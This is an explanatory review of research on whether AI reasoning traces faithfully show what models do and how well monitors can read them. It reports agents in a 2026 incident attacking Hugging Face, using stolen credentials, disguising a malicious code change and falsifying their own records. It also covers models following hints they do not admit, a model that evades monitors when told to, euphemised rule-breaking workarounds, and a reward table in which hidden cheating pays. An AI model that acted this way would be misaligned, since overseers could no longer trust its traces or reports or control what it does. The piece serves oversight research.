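Researchers disagree about how much these results should worry a supervisor. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that people should not treat a reasoning trace as an explanation of how a model works, and that many already do. It estimates that nearly a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also presented them as a way to interpret models. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 did so.

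*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that an explanation can omit a hint without being unfaithful. Equating omission with unfaithfulness assumes that everything happening inside a model could be written out as a list of steps. Any readable account has to leave something out, and a trace that omits the hint might still correctly describe how the model assessed the options.

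This is a fair objection to drawing strong conclusions from hint tests alone. Young's two methods of counting disagree largely because it is unclear what a trace has to state. But the objection does not account for all of the evidence. In the river example, the model applied different standards of argument to a question and its reverse. Neither omission nor faulty recall explains this, although the contradiction does not show an intention to deceive. For the shop's manager, an omission can be as harmful as a false statement if the agent leaves out the only reason it chose stored prices.

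Failing to mention a cue matters less when the cue has no effect on the answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that in 67–76% of cases models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue, and that many did not mention the cue. It treats this omission as hidden unfaithfulness. But if the cue did not affect the answer, an explanation can omit it and still name the real causes. A supervisor might still want to know about the cue, for example if it was a leaked answer key.

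METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a different reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The paper examines whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, which is a weaker requirement than a complete account. METR compares a trace to a scratchpad. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need the scratchpad for a long calculation or a complicated plan.

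METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test using questions that models could not answer without a clue. When a model needed to reason to use the clue, its reasoning trace almost always gave an automated monitor enough information to detect that the model had used it.

This fits most of the other results. All of Young's hints either stated the answer or put it in a fixed position, so following them took no reasoning. The lean towards yes or no in Arcuschin's pairs was just as simple. The Putnam problems did require reasoning, and although the model's traces never disclosed its shortcut, a careful reader could find the gap. Traces on hard tasks may therefore help readers detect shortcuts even when the shortcuts aren't disclosed.

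METR's argument is most reassuring about elaborate misconduct, such as an agent planning over many steps to conceal a failed test. It is less reassuring for the shop's manager, because a passing remark can sway an agent without the agent using a scratchpad. Simple influences like this are the kind that hint tests most often find missing from traces.

According to Arcuschin and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that other methods of explaining models also struggle to be faithful, and convey less than a chain-of-thought trace does. This is a good reason to keep reading traces, but it doesn't make an individual trace more reliable.

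Hint tests may also stop working as models improve. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. When a model ignores hints, the test has few changed answers to count. Ignoring hints is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model's explanations are faithful. The problem is not universal, since the 12 models in Young's results still followed between 20.2% and 44.6% of the hints on average.

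### Explanations that predict behaviour

If an explanation names the real causes of an answer, it should let a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. The shop's agent might explain that it recommended stored prices because the page was slow. A reader would then expect the agent to recommend the same thing even if the manager had never mentioned storing things. The manager can test this by repeating the request without that remark.

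Developers can also train models on this test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts trained models to write traces that support such predictions. Arcuschin and colleagues report that this raised the accuracy of a monitor reading the traces by 35 percentage points. They also report that Turpin and others (2025) reduced the share of influenced answers that went undetected from 88% to 6% by training models to mention the cues that influence them.

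In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) place such methods in a broader programme. Standard training scores each response separately, but a sycophantic response can look sensible on its own. The fault appears only when someone compares it with the response to a user who holds the opposite opinion. Pres and colleagues propose scoring related responses together and penalising conflicts between them. The same approach can compare a model's description of its behaviour with what it does.

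If the manager's remarks influence the agent but it denies this, a developer can remove the conflict by training it either to admit the influence or to resist it. Pres and colleagues want to use both approaches. However, a consistent agent can still behave badly, for example by recommending stored prices to everybody. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made deliberately flawed test models more sycophantic.

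To train a model to explain itself, a developer can record how the model behaves, write correct explanations of that behaviour and train the model on them. But the training also changes the behaviour, so the explanations may be out of date before training ends. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this can matter less than one would expect.

They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and recorded whether the hint changed its answer. They then trained it to answer questions of the form "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" At the same time, a second part of the training kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones:

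$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{recorded explanation}) + \lambda \cdot \text{(drift from the original answers)}$$

The drift term is a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and λ sets its weight. Training makes the whole quantity small, but some drift remains.

Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the recorded explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way. In such cases the model tended to report, correctly, that removing the hint would not change its answer, whereas a model that had only memorised the recorded explanations would still claim that the hint mattered. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure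 was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests.

Coupling disappeared when the researchers removed the drift term. It depended less on keeping the model close to the original than on training with explanations that mostly matched the model's current behaviour. In one experiment, they rewrote the explanations at every step to control what share was correct. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct and collapsed at 60%. But an experiment with different learning rates did not fit this account, so other conditions probably matter too.

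The researchers also trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour instead of its own. The two sets of explanations agreed on only 53% of questions, yet the trained Qwen still described its own behaviour better than Llama's. However, the share of correct explanations fell from 88% to 69%.

The model's explanations also stayed coupled to its behaviour when it was trained on other data at the same time. For example, Guo and colleagues added warm, empathetic conversations, which make models more sycophantic. The model's answers to hinted questions shifted, and its explanations shifted with them, even though it had no new explanations to learn from. If this holds more widely, an agent could report that an update has made it easier to sway. Such a report would have been useful to OpenAI before it released its sycophantic GPT-4o.

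Some evidence also suggests that the explanations draw on the process that produces the answers. When the researchers copied internal activity from one question to another, the changes that affected the model's answer also affected its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model without coupling.

### Causes nobody thought to change

Guo and colleagues' question names the hint, so whoever asks it must already have a possible influence in mind. The shop's manager remembers making the remark about storing things, and could ask the agent whether it would have made the same recommendation without it. But the manager would not think to ask whether the agent chose stored prices because many programming tutorials in its training data recommend them. Each of Guo's models also learned to explain only one kind of influence, and the researchers leave open whether broader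 training would work.

The other tests have the same limitation, because a model's explanation can mention every planted hint and still omit influences that no researcher varied. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore describe consistent behaviour across related questions as necessary for a faithful trace, but not sufficient.

The faithfulness rate is also easy to inflate because it doesn't count false admissions. A model that ended every explanation with "the hint influenced me" would score 100%, even though that statement would have been false in about two thirds of the tests in Young's experiment. A developer who rewards admissions also has to penalise false ones. Guo and colleagues do this by including cases in which the correct explanation is that nothing would change.

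Changing one thing at a time is also harder when an agent works for hours. Two runs from the same request can differ by chance in which files the agent opens and which remedies it tries, so the manager would need many runs to tell whether the remark had an effect. Arcuschin and colleagues had this difficulty even with yes-or-no questions. When they collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the pairs they had counted as contradictory no longer qualified.

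## Evidence from inside the model

When Lanham and colleagues cut a reasoning trace short and asked the model to answer, it often gave the same answer it would have given after the full trace. The model may have had this answer before it began to write, or it may have worked it out only when asked. Researchers who have a copy of the model can look for the answer inside it without interrupting the trace.

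A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which its layers update one after another. Unlike the weights, activations change with every text the model processes. A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from the activations, such as the answer the model will give. *Steering* means altering the activations while the model runs to see whether its output changes. A probe can show that the answer was available before the trace began, and steering can test whether the pattern the probe found affects the answer.

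### The answer before the trace

Cox and colleagues gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about a man using his iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. For each kind, they recorded the activations just before the trace on 500 questions. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other:

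$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes. The researchers measured the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

| Kind of question | Probe's success, lowest and highest of five models | Average gain in accuracy from writing a trace |
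|---|---|---|
| Is there an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points |
| Is this action acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points |
| Does this follow from the description? | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points |

The probe did best where the trace was of little use. On the logic questions in the last row, the models probably worked out more of the answer while writing.

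Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model has made a final decision. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with a misleading trace changed between 52% and 78% of answers to the anachronism questions. The models had an answer early, but a misleading trace could still change it. The probe may also be detecting a general idea instead of the answer. For the anachronism questions, the words most closely associated with the probe's direction included "impossible".

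### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

To test whether this direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of $w$ to its activations at every token it wrote:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

Here $x$ is the original activations, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. This push changed answers more often than an equally strong push in a random direction, especially in the two largest models. Random pushes also changed many answers, in some cases about half, as would happen if the push had reduced the model to guessing.

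An AI grader then sorted a random sample of 200 traces that led to wrong answers. In 47, the answer followed from a false premise. For example, one model read that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, wrote that this meant Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada had won. Another 40 had true premises but an answer that did not follow from them. One of these stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement. Another 108 had both faults, and some of these were gibberish. The grader called the other five sound, presumably by mistake. When it graded the sample again, it gave the same verdict on 81.5% of the traces.

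Traces with both kinds of fault became more common as the push grew stronger, so many of them probably show a damaged model. The first group is more informative because those models could still build an orderly argument for an answer that the researchers had imposed. The limes case is harder to interpret because the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, and may only have influenced the choice of the last word. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the push before that point. Their experiment also can't show how often models invent premises when nobody is steering them.

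Except on anachronisms, the probe was much less successful with GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. Steering had almost no more effect than a random push. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the trace and depend on it more. That would help supervisors, but the evidence comes from one model and a steering method that may not suit it.

### Tracing two calculations

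Steering shows that a pattern affects the model's answer, but not the steps by which the model reaches it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable model to imitate Haiku's internal processing, using 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as "the sum ends in 5". For each prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others. They then suppressed some features in Haiku and checked whether its output changed as the map predicted.

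When researchers asked a model for the sum of 36 and 59, a map of its internal computation showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

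Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe how people add. The method it describes is at least a valid way to reach 95.

In the other, more worrying case, the researchers asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the map, it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the trace consistently ended at those instead. On an easy problem, the square root of 64, the model always reached 8, whatever the user suggested.

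Hint tests had already shown that models can follow a suggestion without admitting it. The map also shows that the suggestion shaped an intermediate step, which then appeared to support the answer. A reader who checked only that 5 × 0.8 is 4 would have found nothing wrong, but a calculator could have revealed that the cosine is about 0.755, not 0.8, if the angle is in radians. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary, reports that when nobody suggested an answer, the trace described using a calculator, while the map showed only a guess. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method could have missed a real calculation.

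The method misses a good deal. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also chose the cosine problem because they already suspected what the model would do. The map doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method doesn't trace how a model selects which earlier words to use.

Another of their cases complicates the idea of a faithful explanation, because an explanation that named only the strongest cause of the model's answer would have left out the one a supervisor most needed to know. Other researchers had trained the model to please reward models by exploiting their known biases, one of which favoured chocolate in recipes, and had penalised it for mentioning these biases. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered chocolate. Features representing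 the biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for ordinary cooking. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to vegetables.

### Learning to ignore one's own steps

With ordinary questions, nobody has a list of the steps that a model ought to take. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, therefore trained very small models on a task with exactly one correct step. The model receives a short sum, writes a simpler sum and then writes the answer:

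$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The answer is 96 because the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock.

Their first definition of faithfulness, *consistency*, requires both the step and the answer to be correct. Their stricter definition, *causal dependence*, requires the answer to follow from the written step even after someone changes that step. If the researchers replace 18 with 50, a model that uses its step should answer 31 (50 − 19), while a model that calculates directly from the question will still answer 96. Both models write the same text before the change, so a reader can't tell them apart even by checking every line.

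Wang and colleagues put random errors into the training examples to find out when models learn to skip the written step. In one experiment, they corrupted about 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps, but kept the final answer correct for the original question. At first, the model calculated its answer from the step and was right about 90% of the time. Later, it compared the step with the question. When they disagreed, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers, so it had learned to detect the inconsistency before it learned how to resolve it. By the end of training, it calculated its answer directly from the question and was right about 99% of the time.

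Skipping the step improved accuracy because the steps were less reliable than the questions. When the error rates were reversed, the model kept using its step. It also used the step when there were no errors, although either method would then have given perfect answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since answering from the step takes one operation and answering from the question takes two. When they made the questions harder, the steps had to contain more errors before models began to skip them.

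They also report that shortcuts make models less faithful. In a version where the last operation was multiplication, models seemed to depend less on their step when the multiplier was 0, 2 or half the size of the number circle, which often makes the answer 0. Part of this follows from the arithmetic, because when the multiplier is 0, changing the step cannot change the answer even for a model that uses it.

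Wang and colleagues suggest that long training on written reasoning may make larger models less faithful too. If programming tutorials often recommend the right remedy but explain it badly, the shop's agent could learn to write such explanations while choosing its remedies by other means. But most of the models in the study had only three layers, and they learned by predicting text, not from a supervisor's rewards. When they began to skip also varied between training runs, and a five-layer model began much sooner.

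### What a model can put into words

A supervisor who asks an agent for its reasons can learn only what the agent can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find the reportable part of the activity inside Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that word next or later on. They then looked for these patterns while the model was doing other tasks.

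When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such replacements produced the intended new answer 54–70% of the time, depending on the model.

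These patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Most of the information about any concept lay outside them, but this information had little influence on what the model reported. In one test, the researchers told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice with another. Altering the reportable part of the concept brought the new choice into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they altered the rest.

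Another experiment illustrates the main weakness of probes, which is that they can find a pattern the model isn't using for the task at hand. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern for "Spanish" had been equally easy to find in both tasks, so a probe would have found it both times, although the model was using it only to answer the questions.

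The model could also use information that did not appear in these patterns. For example, it broke lines of text at the right width although the patterns showed no sign of a character count. When asked how long the lines were, it produced a count and answered correctly. Replacing that count changed its answer but not where it broke the lines. So an agent's report can be accurate and still come from a different process than the behaviour it describes. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that models don't need the reportable patterns for most of what they do, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

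The manager's remark about storing things could have influenced the agent in this automatic way, in which case asking the agent about it might reveal nothing. Gurnee and colleagues did not test influences of that kind. Their results on difficult reasoning are more encouraging. Suppressing the reportable patterns made the model much worse at answering questions that needed an unspoken step. It reduced performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This supports METR's comparison of a trace to a scratchpad.

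They also found that training a model's explanations can change its behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but never trained its behaviour when it wasn't interrupted. That behaviour improved anyway, and removing the newly acquired patterns largely undid the improvement. Rewarding good reasons may therefore improve a model's behaviour as well as its explanations, but the experiment doesn't show that the model's stated reasons for a particular decision are the true ones.

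### From one answer to a day's work

The shop's manager can't use any of these methods, because they require access to the model's activations and someone able to interpret them. The agent's developer could, but the probes in Cox and colleagues' study are poorly suited to an agent's work. They needed hundreds of questions with the same two possible answers, whereas an agent can recommend many different remedies. An agent also has no single moment at which its reasoning begins, because it alternates between reading files, writing and running programs.

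A developer could instead build a probe for something that recurs across tasks, such as a user's remark swaying the agent. This would require many examples in which a remark was known to have had an effect. The developer would have to find them by running the same requests with and without the remark, and any mistakes in those tests would carry over to the probe.

Gurnee and colleagues' method needs no such examples, so it can find things nobody was looking for. In safety tests, it found patterns for "fake" and "fictional" when the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested, and removing them sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. But the basic method finds only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and it produces a list of words, not an argument. If "price" and "old" appeared while the agent was changing the checkout page,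 someone would still have to work out whether the agent had noticed the problem, dismissed it or merely read those words in a file.

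## Reading full reasoning traces in practice

The agent's reasoning trace might settle that question. If the agent had thought about price changes in words, anyone who read the whole trace would find the passage. Supervisors could then read everything instead of relying on critiques, debates and short explanations, which all depend on somebody choosing what to show.

A reasoning trace can be too long to read, too hard to follow, or incomplete. Hiring more readers would help only with the length. Christiano rejects full accounts because an expert often cannot put a judgement into words, which leaves the account incomplete however many people read it.

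### Two thousand readers

In September 2026 Anthropic reported running 30,000 agents at once. If each agent wrote 1,000 words an hour, together they would write 30 million words an hour. At a reading speed of 250 words a minute, or 15,000 an hour, keeping up would take 2,000 people reading without a break. To cover nights and weekends with 40-hour weeks, the company would need 8,400 readers.

The figure of 1,000 words may be much too low. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills in isolation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts from that week, many of them millions of tokens long. A transcript of two million tokens has roughly 1.5 million words, which would take one person 100 hours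 to read. If all 1,300 were that long, reading them would take more than 70 years of full-time work. Although these transcripts include the output of programs as well as reasoning, and OpenAI had let some of the agents reason for far longer than its products allow, a full-time reader would still have fallen behind a single agent.

A judge in a debate can follow one path through a large argument because an opponent picks the path, but someone reading a reasoning trace has no opponent to pick one.

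### Samples and summaries

The easiest remedy is to read a random sample. Suppose an agent's developer has a million traces, of which 100 contain a serious fault. A 1% sample is 10,000 traces. On average it will contain one of the faulty traces, and it has a 37% chance of containing none. At least 90 or so of the faulty traces will almost certainly go unread.

Samples are much better for studying common behaviour. When METR picked 30 of the agents at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating agent, which was enough to show that the coordinator mattered. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports on an automated analysis of 2,184 of 25,000 records of agents taking tests. In one record, a model came across the test's data in a web search and took the answer from there. One such case proves that agents take such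 shortcuts, but a developer who wants to catch every instance has to look at every record.

Summaries of every trace would be short enough to read, but a summary is another explanation, so it can also be a rationalisation. The shop's agent could omit the manager's remark about storing things from a summary of its own trace as easily as from its final answer. A separate model has no decision of its own to justify, but it can adopt the agent's point of view. METR found this when it used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the transcripts. One of the agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying it was,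 because the other agents had approved the change. METR had no specific evidence that either copy meant to mislead.

Reasoning summaries may also be missing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found up to 80% of them missing when it ran OpenAI's newest model on long simulated hacking tasks.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

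A language model can read every trace and flag the suspicious ones for people. Researchers call such a model a monitor. Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of bad traces and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, and give it the same million traces:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad traces | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless traces | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The monitor raises about 10,100 flags, of which 95 are real:

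$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

If a person needs 20 minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 3,400 hours, or 35 hours for each real fault. Reading every trace would take far longer, about 67,000 hours at 1,000 words per trace. But a person who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms will find it hard to give the next flag full attention. For half of the flags to mark real faults, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless trace in 10,500.

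A second monitor could recheck the flags. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 190 flags would remain, of which 90 would be real. In practice, two models will often flag the same harmless traces, so the gain would be smaller.

OpenAI has its monitor grade each flag by severity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial on 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on requests from OpenAI staff. The monitor gave one of the two lowest grades to 13.62% of Astra's attempts, or about 7,400, and one of the two highest to only 34. People can easily read 34 transcripts, but they then depend on the monitor's grading, and a serious fault graded as minor may get no more attention than one the monitor missed. Another problem is that, according to OpenAI, only false alarms and planted tests have ever triggered the highest grade.

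### Measuring what a monitor can learn

Researchers measure how much monitors learn from traces by asking them questions about behaviour that can be checked in another way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of this kind, set in 24 environments. In some, researchers plant a hint and the monitor must judge whether it affected the agent's answer, much as in the tests of explanations. In others, the agent works on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify which steps the agent took. In a third group, the monitor answers a question about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a programming task.

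The main score multiplies the monitor's success on the two kinds of case:

$$\text{score} = (\text{share of true cases it flags}) \times (\text{share of other cases it leaves alone})$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0. The imaginary monitor above would score 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, which is high even though 99% of its flags were false. The score doesn't depend on how rare the bad traces are, so a developer can't use it to predict how many false alarms will occur in practice.

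*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores monitors differently. It compares the share of successes that the monitor attributes to a planted hint with the smallest share that the hint must have caused. If a hint raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 80%, it must have caused at least half of the successes, so a monitor that attributes half of them to the hint gets the maximum score of 1. A monitor that attributes all of them to the hint also gets 1, so a developer would need to measure false alarms separately.

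In almost every setting, OpenAI's monitors did much better with the trace than with only the agent's actions and answers. Longer traces were also easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but this took more computing, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. The traces revealed much less on a test of sycophancy, the influence that the shop's manager has most reason to worry about.

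The monitors also did better when the agent had to answer a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint "in a meaningful way". Most of the gain came from the agent's new reasoning about the question, and less from its reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. They are encouraging for selective explanation, because asking about one possible influence produced information that was unclear in the original trace.

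OpenAI has since released data and code from these tests and added results to its published reports on several earlier models, so that other companies can report comparable figures.

### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

METR's investigation is the best public account of people trying to read traces on a large scale. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

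The investigators started with only some of the transcripts from the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. OpenAI selected most of these with a text search for the board's location. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol then read them, looked for patterns and picked out excerpts for people to check. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Sol also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could read.

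The investigators caught several mistakes. Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which they didn't notice for some time. It also described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Its estimates depended on how it understood the question. It estimated that about 20% of agents showed an interest in altering their own records by a strict reading, but around 50% by a looser one. METR expects that other errors remain. METR also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it, which was a real concern because other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack.

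Even the excerpts were hard to follow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning that begins "Need respect JAN hold." This makes sense only to someone who knows that an agent whose name began with JAN had asked the others to wait. The investigators first thought PHASEONE was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was usually an agent's name. They had already read the word many times, so more reading would not have been enough without someone to explain it.

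The records were also incomplete. To measure the gaps, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the step where an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In at least 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

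Despite these faults, the traces helped the investigators understand the agents' motives. The agents' reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, because they wrongly believed that the right answer would not be enough. From the actions alone, an outsider would probably have assumed that they were trying to steal the test's answers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, as saying that a lack of traces "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

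The investigators knew that something had gone wrong, roughly when, and which agents to look at, and they had seven agreed questions to answer. A supervisor approving everyday work lacks these advantages and reads the trace before anything has gone wrong, so they also have to work out which questions to ask.

### Astra's less informative traces

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where nobody encouraged the models to hide anything, a monitor that read only the traces did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths, and a monitor that read both the traces and the actions generally did worse too. A monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra.

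Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed among longer traces but did not close everywhere. In one test about health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers while its trace gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. This rationalisation persisted in longer traces. Yet Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. On programming tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a euphemism can mislead a monitor whether or not it is deliberate.

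*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. One condition is that the trace adds something to what the actions already show, so a shrinking gap between what the two reveal is a warning sign. Astra's results fit this pattern, although part of the change is good news because some of its answers had become more candid.

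OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off. Astra could do many more tasks this way than earlier models could, including some that require an immediate number, with no room for working in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage without a trace, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this mode to users. But the result makes METR's comparison of a trace to a scratchpad less reassuring, because a model that can do more without a scratchpad leaves less reasoning to read. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even where the model did need its trace. The paper examines only whether a monitor can identify the key factors in a model's computation, on the grounds that no trace can or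 should record every detail.

The cause of Astra's decline is in dispute. According to Gizmodo, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had partly developed Astra with recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. The model can then do more of its work without text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that the company had used the technique. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its traces, which is one part of the problem. It does not say the same there about Astra's ability to work without a trace. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the wider decline to the models' growing intelligence.

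Control over traces matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to please a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of this control as a safeguard. OpenAI tests for it by giving a model a question and an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lower-case letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7%, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%, so the earlier reassurance no longer applies. This doesn't prove that Astra's ordinary traces are less honest. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test.

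When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. But a more sensitive monitor, built for one of the tests, read the full record and caught it almost every time.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the company's findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and says that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than Sol. The point about instructions applies to only part of the evidence, because the ordinary tests also showed a decline. The comparison with Sol depends partly on a monitor's flags, and a model that reveals less could be flagged less often. That probably doesn't fully explain Astra's lower rate, because the most serious flags were for actions such as deleting data, which leave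 a record. OpenAI amended the system card on 9 September to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

Some of the strongest reactions came from inside OpenAI. The Stack quotes Korbak as "deeply worried", because monitoring traces is central to the company's safety strategy and has no good substitute. His colleague Micah Carroll called for companies to agree on limits, so that they don't compete by releasing models that are ever harder to monitor. OpenAI says it will not let monitorability decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well, but Gizmodo points out that it has not said how it would define that limit. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported that the AI Security Institute also found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. On that evidence, all three objections to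 reading full traces apply to the newest model, and the only improvement is that its traces are shorter.

### Why rewarding a clean trace can backfire

A developer who finds cheating in a trace will want to penalise it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3, while a cheat earns 1. The developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the trace mentions cheating.

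| What the agent does | Reward before the penalty | Reward after it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1 | 1 |

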